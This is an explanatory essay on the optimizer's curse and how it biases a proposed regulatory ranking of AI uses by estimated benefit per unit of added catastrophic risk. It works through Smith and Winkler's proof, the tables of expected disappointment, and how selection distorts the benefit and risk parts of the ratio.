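# The optimizer's curse when ranking AI uses by estimated benefit-to-risk ratio

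## Ranking AI uses by benefit per unit of risk

When someone compares several options using uncertain estimates and picks the one with the best estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates aren't biased high or low. This statistical effect is called the optimizer's curse. James Smith and Robert Winkler described it in a 2006 paper on decision analysis, the practice of putting numbers on options before choosing among them. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reprints some of the paper's central pages.

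The optimizer's curse matters for a proposal in which a regulator would score every use of AI by its expected benefit divided by the risk of catastrophe it adds, then allow the highest-scoring uses until their combined risk reaches a fixed limit. The risks are estimates, some of them very rough, and the regulator would be selecting the uses whose estimates look best.

### The terms

A use is a specified application of an AI system that someone can allow or refuse, such as designing vaccines, searching software automatically for security flaws, reading medical scans, or running AI research experiments with little human supervision. The application must be specified because the same system often serves very different ends. Zakaria (2026) notes in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that biological design tools could speed up work on drugs and vaccines, and that someone could repurpose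 the same models to develop a new pathogen or get around existing countermeasures. "Vaccine design" as a use therefore has to include conditions on who gets access and under what safeguards, and its risk includes the chance that those conditions fail.

The benefit of a use here is its expected benefit, the average across possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. This section measures the benefit of every use in dollars a year, though another shared unit, such as lives saved, would also work.

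The ranking needs a threshold for what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgments of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers set the threshold at more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in financial losses, or comparable harm. Any such threshold would work for the ranking, provided every assessor uses the same one.

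Only the probability of catastrophe that a use adds counts against it. This is the probability if the regulator allows the use minus the probability if the regulator refuses it. Criminals attacked computer networks long before they had AI, so the danger that already existed is not counted. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for cyberattacks. It models the steps of an attack with and without large language models (the systems behind chatbots), and includes the effect of these systems on how many people attempt attacks and how often.

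The benefit-to-risk ratio of a use is its benefit divided by the probability of catastrophe it adds. The risk budget is the fixed limit on the total probability of catastrophe that the allowed uses may add. Similar budgets have been proposed for single systems. *CENTRY* (2026) sets separate limits for the risk from a system's datasets, hardware and models, and requires the system's total risk to stay within the sum of those limits. The proposal here instead spreads one budget over many uses.

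### The rule, with three uses

The selection rule is to allow uses in descending order of benefit-to-risk ratio until the risk budget runs out. Suppose the budget is an added probability of catastrophe of 10 in a million a year, and there are three candidate uses. All the figures are invented.

| Use | Benefit (billion dollars a year) | Added risk (per million, per year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
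| Vaccine design | 60 | 3 | 20 |
| Search for software flaws | 70 | 7 | 10 |
| Automated AI research | 80 | 10 | 8 |

The rule allows vaccine design and then the search for software flaws, which together use exactly the whole risk budget and yield 130 billion dollars a year. A regulator who ranked uses by benefit alone would have allowed automated AI research first, which would have used the whole budget and yielded 80 billion.

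Ranking by this ratio works because the total risk is limited, and the ratio measures the benefit from each unit of it. For each one-in-a-million unit of risk, vaccine design yields 20 billion dollars of benefit, flaw search 10 billion and AI research 8 billion. Once the first two have filled the risk budget, making room for AI research means replacing uses that yield at least 10 billion per unit with one that yields 8 billion, which reduces the total benefit. The same argument works for any number of uses, so if all the figures are right, no other selection with the same total risk can produce more benefit.

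The rule can miss the best combination of uses when each use must be allowed whole or not at all, a familiar difficulty in the knapsack problem (how to pack the most value into a bag that holds a limited weight). With a budget of 9 instead of 10, the rule allows vaccine design and stops at 60 billion because flaw search no longer fits. Flaw search alone would have fitted and yielded 70 billion. The loss is always smaller than the benefit of the first use that does not fit, so it hardly matters when there are dozens of modest uses. It disappears if the regulator can allow part of a use, for instance by licensing some applicants and not others.

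### How far the proposal is from practice

Ranking AI uses by benefit per unit of catastrophic risk is a proposal. No regulator, laboratory or research institute appears to have published such a ranking.

Several existing frameworks resemble a ranking by benefit per unit of risk. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier index that ranked 57 such tools by danger but did not rate their benefits. It marked 13 as red for high concern and 15 as amber for case-by-case follow-up. The Special Competitive Studies Project's framework (SCSP, 2023) covers both harms and benefits, giving regulators ten categories of each and factors for working out how large each is, but its purpose is to decide whether an application is consequential enough to need attention. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) tests an organisation's AI projects separately for value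 and risk, and the results lead to verdicts such as scale up, redesign or stop. A large benefit cannot make up for failing the risk test, whereas under the ratio rule it could.

The closest theoretical work is *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), which models sectors of an economy adopting a technology while society is still learning how dangerous its misuse is. In the model, the best course is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. The model covers the pace of adoption and does not include numerical estimates for a list of uses.

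The ranking doesn't work for uses that reduce risk. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue for speeding up applications that would help people deal with existential risks, for example by improving collective judgment or helping rivals coordinate. If such a use really lowers the probability of catastrophe, its added risk is negative and so is its ratio, which would put it at the bottom of the list. It makes sense to allow these uses first and rank only the rest.

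### Adding the risks up

A budget makes sense only if the regulator can add risks together. Adding them is nearly exact when the risks are small and independent. If one use adds a probability p of catastrophe and another adds q, the probability that at least one of them leads to catastrophe is p + q − pq. If p is 3 in a million and q is 7 in a million, pq is about 2 in a hundred billion. Ignoring it gives a total of 10 in a million, which is too high by about 0.0002%, far less than the errors in the estimates of p and q.

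The probabilities of large or interrelated risks can't simply be added. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe on current trajectories. Those 18 probabilities add up to more than 180 percent, but a probability can't exceed 100 percent. According to GlobeNewswire, the researchers warned against combining the figures at all because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

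Treating the risks of different AI uses as independent can distort the ranking. If two uses give the same attackers the same opportunity, adding their risks counts one catastrophe twice and overstates the total. The sum is too low when two uses are dangerous only in combination. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general AI agents combined with specialised biological tools may have capabilities that are not readily apparent when an evaluator tests either one alone. Independence is therefore a working assumption, and a weak one for uses that interact.

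### What "true" risk means

A risk estimate can be wrong only relative to a true value, and it is hard to say what that value is for a catastrophe that may never happen. The catastrophe either occurs or does not, and neither outcome equals 3 in a million. If the real risk for vaccine design were 30 in a million a year instead of 3, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99.97 percent instead of 99.997, so a decade without one would leave a regulator almost exactly as unsure as before.

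Smith and Winkler define the true value of an option as the expected value an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. They contrast a consultant's 50,000-dollar study with a complete analysis that might cost millions, and note that the true value of a recommended option is typically never revealed. Following their approach, the true risk, benefit and benefit-to-risk ratio of an AI use are the figures that a far better-informed assessment would give. That assessment must still treat the future as unknown, because someone who knew it would put every risk at zero or one.

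Smith and Winkler report in a footnote that an earlier writer, Tani, objected to calling a value "true" because it still depends on what the decision maker knows. Tani preferred to speak of authentic probabilities. Smith and Winkler kept "true" because it was natural and standard.

A more basic objection is that there may be no true risk figure to estimate. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is sceptical of seemingly precise claims about catastrophic risk, and calls for scrutiny of the pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind the mathematics. This is a fair complaint about a single number for all of AI, but it has less force against an estimate for one use, where the assessor has to study those pathways anyway. Insurance also offers some precedent for trying. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required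 insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. However, insurers can produce a price without it being a good one. And if two excellent teams would still differ by a factor of a thousand after years spent estimating the risk of using AI for vaccine design, then "the true risk" does not refer to any particular number, and the ranking is unreliable even before anyone selects a use from it.

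### Three ways for an estimate to be wrong

The team assessing vaccine design might overlook a route to misuse and underestimate the risk, while the team assessing flaw search might count the same attackers twice and overestimate it. Such errors are noise, the part of the error that differs unpredictably from one use to the next.

Common error shifts many estimates in the same direction. In Smith and Winkler's example, an oil company compares several plans for one field. Every plan relies on the same estimate of how much oil is in the ground, so if that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good. For AI, the shared figure might be the number of groups that want to kill on a large scale. If assessors put it at a third of its real value, they will understate the danger of misuse by about the same factor for every AI use whose risk estimate depends on it.

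Systematic bias is an average error present in the estimates of all options before anyone chooses. Unlike common error, it has a predictable direction. One group of assessors might guess the number of would-be attackers too low and another too high, but if developers write the risk assessments and habitually leave out the theft of their models, every new round of assessments will again be too low. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024) gives a reason to suspect a similar bias. In the study, 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public rated possible AI developments drawn from a set of 71, and the experts consistently saw lower risks and greater benefits. The ratings were impressions on a scale, not probabilities of catastrophe, and the gap does not show which group was more accurate, but it suggests that the average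 of a set of estimates can depend on who makes them.

Estimates are unbiased if they have no systematic error, but any one of them can still be very wrong.

### Orders of magnitude

For rare catastrophes, errors in risk estimates are often too large to describe in percentages. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a risk of 30 in a million is one order of magnitude above a risk of 3 in a million. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, each order of magnitude is one unit, so a factor of 100 is two units and a factor of 3 is about half a unit. On this scale, an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low are equally far off, which is how most people think about such errors.

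Taking logarithms also turns division into subtraction. The logarithm of the ratio is the logarithm of the benefit minus the logarithm of the risk, so a risk estimate that is half a unit too low on the log scale makes the ratio half a unit too high. In the table, the ratios of 20, 10 and 8 become 1.3, 1.0 and 0.9, a difference of 0.4 units between the top and bottom.

An error of half a unit is therefore enough to move the use that belongs at the bottom of the list to the top. If assessors put the risk of automated AI research at 3.2 in a million when the true figure is 10, its estimated ratio rises from 8 to 25 and it ranks first. The regulator then allows it along with vaccine design, which leaves no room for flaw search. The regulator believes the two uses add about 6 in a million to the risk, but they really add 13, which is over the limit.

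If the estimate for AI research had been too low by the same amount, AI research would have been left off the list of allowed uses, and the error would not have distorted what the regulator expected from the uses on it. A use can reach the top because its true ratio is high, because noise has raised its estimate, or both, and sorting by estimates cannot distinguish these cases. The claim to be tested is therefore that the uses at the top have overstated ratios on average, even if the errors across all the candidates cancel out. This average error, which arises only because the regulator chose uses by their estimates, is called selection bias.

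## Why the chosen option disappoints on average

When a decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate, and the estimates are noisy enough that the pick could be wrong, that estimate is too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved this for unbiased estimates in *The Optimizer's Curse*, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

### The premises and the proof

The first premise is that the estimates are noisy. A regulator normally has one estimate per use, and even an unbiased estimate will be too high or too low.

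The second premise is that the decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate and expects it to deliver that much. Someone who picked at random would have no reason to expect disappointment, because the error in a randomly chosen option's estimate is zero on average.

The noise must also be large enough to change the choice. If vaccine design is so much better than every other use that no plausible error could push it out of first place, the choice doesn't depend on the errors, so its estimate remains right on average.

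For the proof, call the option with the highest estimate the chosen option and the option with the highest true value the best option. They may or may not be the same. Two things are certain:

- The estimate of the chosen option is at least as high as the estimate of the best option. Otherwise the decision maker would have taken the best option.
- The true value of the chosen option is at most the true value of the best option, by definition.

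Subtracting true values from estimates gives

estimate(chosen) − true(chosen) ≥ estimate(best) − true(best).

The right-hand side is the error in the estimate of the best option. Which option is best is fixed before any estimates are made, so this error averages zero, and the left-hand side, which is the disappointment, must average zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out in its version of the proof that the average is exactly zero only if the chooser is certain to pick the best option. Whenever noise puts another option first, the left-hand side is larger than the right, and because it is never smaller, these differences can't cancel out.

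The chosen option can disappoint on average even though every estimate is right on average, because errors that inflate an option's estimate make it more likely to be chosen. Ben-Haim compares the winning estimate to a student's best grade from several exams. The best grade tends to overstate the student's ability, even if each exam is a fair measure of it.

The proof doesn't require independent errors, normally distributed errors or equal noise for all options. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, showed that selection still produces disappointment when estimates start out with a systematic bias that analysts then remove. The most important premise is that the estimates are unbiased for each given true value. If an assessor has already moved each estimate toward the average of its class, which is Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, this premise doesn't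 hold and the assessor can avoid the curse.

### Three options that are all worth nothing

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each one separately. The errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of one, so about two-thirds of them fall between −1 and 1.

The analyst recommends the option with the highest of the three estimates. That estimate is below zero only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. The other seven times, the analyst predicts a gain that doesn't exist. The highest estimate averages 0.85, and since the option is worth zero, the expected disappointment is also 0.85. No choice could have been a mistake, because all the options are equally good. The proof still works if one of the tied options is labelled "best" in advance, since noise can put either of the others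 ahead of it.

The units don't matter. If all three options were truly worth 50 billion dollars and the noise had a standard deviation of 10 billion, the winner would appear to be worth 58.5 billion on average.

More options give noise more chances to produce a high estimate:

| Number of equally good options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
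| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 15 | 1.74 |

Smith and Winkler calculated the expected disappointment for up to ten options, and Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give the value for 15. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes about two standard deviations for 30 options, and the value for 100 is about 2.5. Most of the disappointment is already present with ten options and it grows slowly after that, so halving a long list of candidates does little to reduce it.

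### When the options really differ

Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, because noise alone then determines their ranking. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with evenly spaced true values, such as −1, 0 and 1, again with noise that had a standard deviation of 1. As the spacing widens, the best option is chosen more often and the disappointment shrinks.

The numbers Smith and Winkler first published for this case were wrong. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants noticed the problem, and Smith and Winkler (2007) traced it to an error in their simulation model in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*. Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years later, still reproduce the old figures.

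| Gap between neighbouring true values | Disappointment printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

Real differences between options reduce the optimizer's curse, but by less than one would expect based on the printed figure. When the gap between options is as large as the noise, the corrected reduction in disappointment is about a third, not about three-quarters. Even when the analyst picks the best option 92 percent of the time, the winning estimate is too high by a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

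Smith and Winkler don't say what the simulation got wrong, but the old figures closely match the result of subtracting the best option's value, instead of the chosen option's, from the winning estimate. At a gap of one, the winning estimate averages about 1.22 and the best option is worth 1, a difference of about 0.22. But the decision maker doesn't always choose the best option, and the chosen one is worth only about 0.68 on average. The average disappointment is therefore about 0.54, which includes the value lost by sometimes choosing a worse option.

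### A general formula

In practice nobody knows the exact gaps between true values. It is more natural to describe a class of options by how widely their true values vary. Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, each estimate adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, and there are n options. The expected disappointment is then

σ² / √(τ² + σ²) × m(n),

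where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation one). These are the numbers in the table of equally good options: 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three, and so on.

The derivation has three steps.

1. An estimate is a true value plus noise. Variances (squared standard deviations) of independent quantities add, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²). They are more spread out than the true values.
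2. The highest of n estimates therefore lies, on average, m(n) × √(τ² + σ²) above the mean of the class.
3. Part of that height is real and part is noise. The expected share due to noise is σ² / (τ² + σ²), the fraction of the estimates' variance that the noise contributes. This follows from the formula that Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give for the expected true value of an option once its estimate is known, although they use σ and τ the other way round.

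Multiplying the height by the share due to noise gives the formula.

The noise σ is squared in the numerator because it both makes the errors larger and gives them more influence over which option is chosen. Doubling σ makes the disappointment almost four times as large when σ is small compared with τ, but only about twice as large when σ is already much larger than τ.

The spread of true values, τ, appears only in the denominator, so the more the options really differ, the less luck affects which one ranks first. If τ is zero, the options are equally good and the formula reduces to σ × m(n). The factor m(n) grows with the number of options. With only one option, m(n) is zero, so the expected disappointment is also zero.

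The following figures are for ten options whose true values have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one:

| Noise σ | Average winning estimate | Average true value of the winner | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |

As the noise in the estimates grows, the top-ranked use has, on average, a higher estimated benefit-to-risk ratio but a lower true one. A regulator who sees an extraordinarily high estimate should therefore ask how precisely anyone can estimate the ratio for uses of that kind before trusting it.

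In every row, the winner is still better than an average option, and even a chooser with perfect information would have got only 1.54. Gelman (2026) makes the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse*, where the curse is that the naive forecast of the decisions' value is too optimistic, not that the decisions are bad. When all the estimates are equally noisy and the options belong to one class, choosing the option with the highest estimate is still best, but it is a mistake to believe that estimate.

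Benefit-to-risk ratios for AI uses are naturally measured in orders of magnitude. Suppose the true ratios of ten uses have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, a factor of about three, and the estimates have noise of the same size. If both are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, the formula gives an expected overestimate of 0.54 orders of magnitude for the top-ranked use, so its ratio will typically look about 3.5 times as good as it is.

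The ratio rule usually allows several uses. If the regulator allows a fixed number of the top-ranked uses, the same derivation applies with m(n) replaced by the average of the highest draws. With ten uses, this factor is 1.54 for the top one, about 1.07 for the top three and 0.74 for the top five. The average disappointment per use falls as more uses are allowed, but the total rises until half are allowed. The total then falls, reaching zero only when all ten are allowed and the ranking has no effect.

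### When some estimates are noisier than others

The formula assumes that every estimate is equally noisy. If some are much noisier than others, the noisier ones are more likely to rank first, because they are more often extreme.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give an artificial example with 20 options. Ten have true values that vary a lot (a standard deviation of 4), and analysts estimate them with little noise (1) but overstate them by 2 on average. The other ten have true values that vary little (a standard deviation of 1), and their estimates have almost no average bias but a lot of noise (10). The best option is nearly always in the first group, but the highest estimate is usually in the second. Correcting the average bias makes the choice worse, because it lowers the first group's estimates by 2 and barely changes the second group's. The true value of the chosen option falls by about 0.4.

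So removing systematic bias doesn't make a ranking safe. Assessors may know a fair amount about the risks of using AI to read medical scans and very little about those of automated AI research. If so, automated AI research is more likely to land at the top or bottom of the list just because its estimate is imprecise. The regulator then allows it if it lands at the top and refuses it if it lands at the bottom.

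### Errors and values that move together

The expected disappointment is smaller when the estimates share error. Smith and Winkler show this with two equally good options, where an analyst is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each one by the same fixed amount.

If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the analyst picks a high one whenever there is one. The chosen estimate is too low the other 25 percent of the time, so the average disappointment is half the fixed amount. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so choosing between them makes no difference and the average disappointment is zero. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always too high and the analyst picks it, so the disappointment is the whole amount.

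An error that raises all the estimates equally doesn't change their ranking, so σ in the formula should include only the error that differs between options. With ten options and σ and τ both equal to one, the disappointment is 1.09. If three-quarters of that error variance is instead common to all the options, σ falls to 0.5 and the disappointment falls to 0.34.

Correlation between the errors removes the predictable disappointment, but the result can still be much worse than forecast. Common error averages zero only over many separate decisions, and a regulator who sets one risk budget from one set of assumptions doesn't make many. In the example where the errors always agree, the analyst's forecast is wrong every time by the full amount of the error.

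Correlated true values have the opposite effect and increase the disappointment. The values of several plans for the same oil field all depend on how rich the field is, so they differ less than the values of plans for different fields. The same is true of several versions of vaccine design with slightly different access rules. The value the options share doesn't affect their ranking, so noise has more influence on which one comes first. In the formula, τ should include only the variation that distinguishes the options. If three-quarters of the variance in true values is common to all ten, the disappointment rises from 1.09 to 1.38.

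### Where the idea came from

Oil companies ran into the problem when bidding for drilling rights. Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, three employees of the oil company Arco, described it in 1971 in "Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations". *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, an article in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, calls their paper the seminal one on the winner's curse.

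They argued that the highest bidder for a tract tends to be a company that has overvalued it. A company whose estimates are correct on average across all the tracts it bids on can therefore still overestimate the ones it wins. The 1975 paper *On Competitive Bidding* tested the claim in a formal model and found that it held much more generally. Capen recalled in AAPG Explorer's *bidding science saved* that the three men had used a lognormal distribution, which is normal on a logarithmic scale, because they saw that pattern in real bids. They simulated the auctions with random numbers because they lacked the computing power for a direct calculation.

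Keith Brown's 1974 note in the *Journal of Finance* examined the apparent bias in revenue estimates for capital investment projects, a setting without rival bidders. According to Rasmusen's (1992) summary of this line of work, estimates for the projects a firm adopts will look over-optimistic because the firm rejects projects with low estimates. Rasmusen adds that later writers used the argument to suggest that managers should deliberately budget conservatively for projects.

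J. Richard Harrison and James March brought the idea to the study of organisations in 1984. They used the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between a decision's outcome and what the decision maker expected. Disappointment is a negative surprise. Smith and Winkler adopted this definition, named the effect the optimizer's curse, and stated it as a theorem for any choice made by comparing estimated values. They also argued that decision analysts had not properly appreciated it.

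Erwann Rogard, Hao Lu and Andrew Gelman independently reached much the same result in a 2007 paper on decision trees, where an analyst has to pick the better branch at many points and then value the whole tree. Gelman reports that the paper has been cited three times in almost twenty years, which he blames partly on its dry title.

### Similar effects

The optimizer's curse is most similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where many bidders estimate the value of one object and the bidder with the highest estimate tends to win. In the optimizer's curse, one decision maker estimates the values of many options. The mathematics is nearly the same, because rival estimates of one object behave like estimates of equally good options. *The Winner's Curse and Linkage* advises a bidder with no prior information to correct for the expected amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the average,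 which is σ × m(n) for normal errors. The winner's curse requires rival bidders, but a regulator ranking AI uses without any rivals can still suffer the optimizer's curse. Some papers, such as *Valuing Winners* (2026), use both names for the same bias.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme measurements to lie further from the average than the true values behind them. It occurs even without anyone making a choice, so uses at the top of the ranking are on average worse than they look and uses at the bottom are better. The optimizer's curse arises because the regulator acts only on the top of the list. The uses that are better than estimated tend to be among those it refused, and it may never hear about them.

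The optimizer's curse can occur even when no data are missing. The regulator can have an estimate for every use, and the estimates at the top of the ranking will still be too high on average. Survivorship bias, by contrast, comes from missing records. Someone who studies only the investment funds that still exist will overstate how well funds perform, because the failed funds have dropped out of the data.

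Systematic optimism in the estimates adds to the disappointment caused by selection. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö illustrate this with equally good options and noise of one, adding 0.5 to every estimate. With a single option, the expected disappointment is 0.5, all of it from optimism. It rises to 1.53 with four options, of which 1.03 comes from selection, and to 2.04 with ten, about three-quarters of it from selection. Training the assessors not to be optimistic would remove 0.5 in each case and leave the rest.

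Disappointment caused by selection is easy to confuse with disappointment caused by systematic bias, because the true value usually becomes known only for the chosen options. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö simulated 100 decisions in which systematic bias caused 44 percent of the disappointment. A standard regression on the chosen options alone attributed all of it to bias. When they also used the estimates of the rejected options, that share fell to 49 percent. An auditor who wants to know why allowed uses turned out worse than promised therefore also needs the scores of the refused uses.

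## What happens when the ranked quantity is a ratio

An estimated benefit-to-risk ratio can be too high because the benefit estimate is too high, the risk estimate is too low, or both. Suppose vaccine design truly yields 60 billion dollars a year at an added risk of 3 in a million, which gives a ratio of 20 billion dollars per one-in-a-million risk. If assessors put the benefit at 75 billion and the risk at 1.5 in a million, the estimated ratio is 50 billion, or 2.5 times the true ratio. The error in the benefit estimate contributes a factor of 1.25 and the error in the risk estimate a factor of 2.

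Choosing the highest ratio favours uses whose benefits are overestimated or whose risks are underestimated. When the two errors are independent, most of the overstatement in the ratio comes from the noisier estimate. For rare catastrophes, that is probably the risk estimate, because benefits can often be measured in sales or hours saved, while the catastrophe may never have happened.

### How selection divides the error

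Because the log of the ratio is the log of the benefit minus the log of the risk, its error is a difference too:

error in log(ratio) = error in log(benefit) − error in log(risk)

In the vaccine example, the benefit error is about +0.1 orders of magnitude and the risk error is −0.3. The ratio's error is therefore 0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.4 orders of magnitude.

A use's estimated log ratio can be above the average of its class for four reasons: its true benefit is high, its true risk is low, its benefit estimate is too high, or its risk estimate is too low. If these four contributions to the log ratio are independent and normally distributed, each accounts, on average, for a share of the excess proportional to its variance, because a contribution that varies more is more likely to produce an extreme total.

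Let σ_B be the noise in the benefit estimates and σ_R the noise in the risk estimates, both in orders of magnitude. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true log ratios. The noise variance of the ratio is then σ_B² + σ_R², and the formula for expected disappointment splits in two:

expected overstatement of benefit = σ_B² / √(τ² + σ_B² + σ_R²) × m(n)

expected understatement of risk = σ_R² / √(τ² + σ_B² + σ_R²) × m(n)

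The two lines differ only in the variance in the numerator. If the errors in the risk estimates have twice the standard deviation of those in the benefit estimates, the risk error of the top use is on average four times as large as its benefit error.

As long as the errors are independent, a higher benefit estimate or a lower risk estimate always improves a use's chance of selection, so on average the chosen uses have overestimated benefits and underestimated risks. This result doesn't require a normal distribution, although the exact proportions do.

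Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, simulated project selection when benefit and cost estimates are about equally noisy. They took 461 proposed Swedish road and rail investments, added independent noise to the benefits and costs, and selected the 100 with the highest estimated benefit-cost ratios. With noise of about 30 percent in each estimate, the selected projects' benefits were overstated and their costs understated by roughly 15 percent each.

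Animal breeders see a version of this effect that comes from real differences between animals instead of errors. In *Including ratio traits in multiple trait selection*, Van der Werf (2026) predicted that selecting beef cattle for a low ratio of feed eaten to weight gained would raise weight gain by 0.38 genetic standard deviations and lower feed intake by only 0.04. Weight gain had slightly more genetic variation relative to its average than feed intake, and the two were strongly correlated. In pigs, *Bayesian estimation of direct and correlated responses to selection* reports a large fall in feed intake and a smaller change in growth, possibly because feed intake was more heritable. A breeder who looks only at the ratio can't tell which of its parts has changed.

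### An illustrative example with 20 uses

Suppose a regulator ranks 20 uses whose true benefits and true risks vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. The benefit estimates have noise of 0.3 orders of magnitude (a factor of two), and the risk estimates have noise of 1.0 (a factor of ten). These figures are invented, and the noise in real estimates would have to be measured.

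The four variances are 0.25 for true benefit, 0.25 for true risk, 0.09 for benefit noise and 1.00 for risk noise, which add up to 1.59. The highest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, so the winning estimate is on average 1.87 × √1.59 = 2.35 orders of magnitude above the class average. Risk noise accounts for 63 percent of that gap, benefit noise for 6 percent, and true differences in benefit and risk for the remaining 31 percent.

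Converted back from logarithms, the top use looks like this:

| | Estimated, relative to a typical use | True, relative to a typical use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 3.2 times as large | 2.3 times as large | 1.4-fold too high |
| Risk | 71 times smaller | 2.3 times smaller | 30-fold too low |
| Ratio | 226 times as large | 5.5 times as large | 41-fold too high |

These are geometric averages, calculated by averaging the logarithms and converting back. The geometric average of a 10-fold and a 1,000-fold error is 100-fold, while the ordinary average is 505-fold. The geometric average describes a typical case better when a few errors are enormous.

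If a typical use in this class adds a risk of 10 in a million a year, the top use appears to add about 0.14 in a million but really adds about 4.3. It is safer than average, but its risk estimate is about 30 times too low, while the estimate for the use at the bottom of the list is about 30 times too high.

Better benefit estimates would hardly help. Halving the noise in the benefit estimates reduces the overstatement of the ratio from 41-fold to 35-fold, but the understatement of risk grows slightly, from 30-fold to 33-fold, because risk noise then has more influence on which use ranks first. Halving the noise in the risk estimates reduces the overstatement of the ratio to about 5-fold and the understatement of risk to about 3-fold. Money spent on assessment should therefore go mostly to estimating risk.

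In the same example, a regulator who ignored the risk estimates and picked the use with the highest estimated benefit would get a true ratio 6.3 times that of a typical use, compared with 5.5 times for one who picked the highest estimated ratio. The ratio rule does worse because it gives both estimates the same weight on the logarithmic scale, even though the risk estimates are far less reliable. With risk noise of 0.5 instead of 1.0, the ratio rule gives 10 times the typical ratio, compared with 6.3 times for picking by benefit alone.

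Van der Werf found that breeders whose only goal was a better ratio still did slightly better if they used the ratio together with one of its components, which is a good reason to keep the benefit and risk estimates in separate columns after calculating the ratio. The gain was tiny in the cattle example, where the two components were estimated about equally well.

### When one misjudgement affects both estimates

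If errors in the benefit and risk estimates are independent, the chosen uses will tend to have both overstated benefits and understated risks. But the errors may not be independent. An assessor who overrates how well a system can design proteins will probably overestimate both the benefit of using it for vaccine design and the danger of someone misusing it.

Suppose that misjudging a system's capability moves the benefit estimate by 0.2 orders of magnitude and the risk estimate by 0.7 in the same direction. Overrating the system then lowers the estimated benefit-to-risk ratio by 0.5 orders of magnitude, and underrating it raises the ratio by the same amount. The top-ranked uses therefore tend to be ones where assessors underrated the system and so underestimated both the benefit and the risk.

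Independent errors in the benefit estimates push the other way, because selection still favours uses whose benefits happen to look too large. Which effect wins depends on the correlation ρ between the benefit error and the risk error of the same use. The expected benefit error among chosen uses is proportional to

σ_B² − ρσ_Bσ_R = σ_B × (σ_B − ρσ_R).

The first term is the upward bias from noise in the benefit estimate, and the second is the downward bias from risk errors that also lower the benefit estimate. The net bias is positive only if ρ is less than σ_B / σ_R, the benefit noise divided by the risk noise. In the example, that ratio is 0.3 / 1.0 = 0.3, so even a modest positive correlation can remove or reverse the overstatement of benefit.

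The matching expression for the understatement of risk is σ_R × (σ_R − ρσ_B). This would be negative only if ρ exceeded 1.0 / 0.3, or about 3.3, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. So when risk is the noisier quantity, selection always favours uses whose risks are understated.

The table repeats the 20-use example with different correlations:

| Correlation ρ | Benefit of the top use | Risk of the top use | Ratio of the top use |
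|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.1-fold too high | 36-fold too low | 77-fold too high |
| 0 | 1.4-fold too high | 30-fold too low | 41-fold too high |
| 0.3 | correct on average | 27-fold too low | 27-fold too high |
| 0.6 | 1.4-fold too low | 24-fold too low | 17-fold too high |
| 0.9 | 2.1-fold too low | 21-fold too low | 10-fold too high |

A strong positive correlation between the errors in the benefit and risk estimates makes the ratio much more accurate, mainly because the errors cancel in the division. It improves the risk estimate much less, which is still too low by a factor of 21 at a correlation of 0.9.

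The same condition appears in van der Werf's analysis of breeding. When breeders select for a lower ratio of feed to growth, feed intake falls only if the genetic correlation between feed intake and growth is smaller than the ratio of their relative variations. In the cattle data, the correlation was 0.72, just below the threshold of 0.77, so feed intake barely changed.

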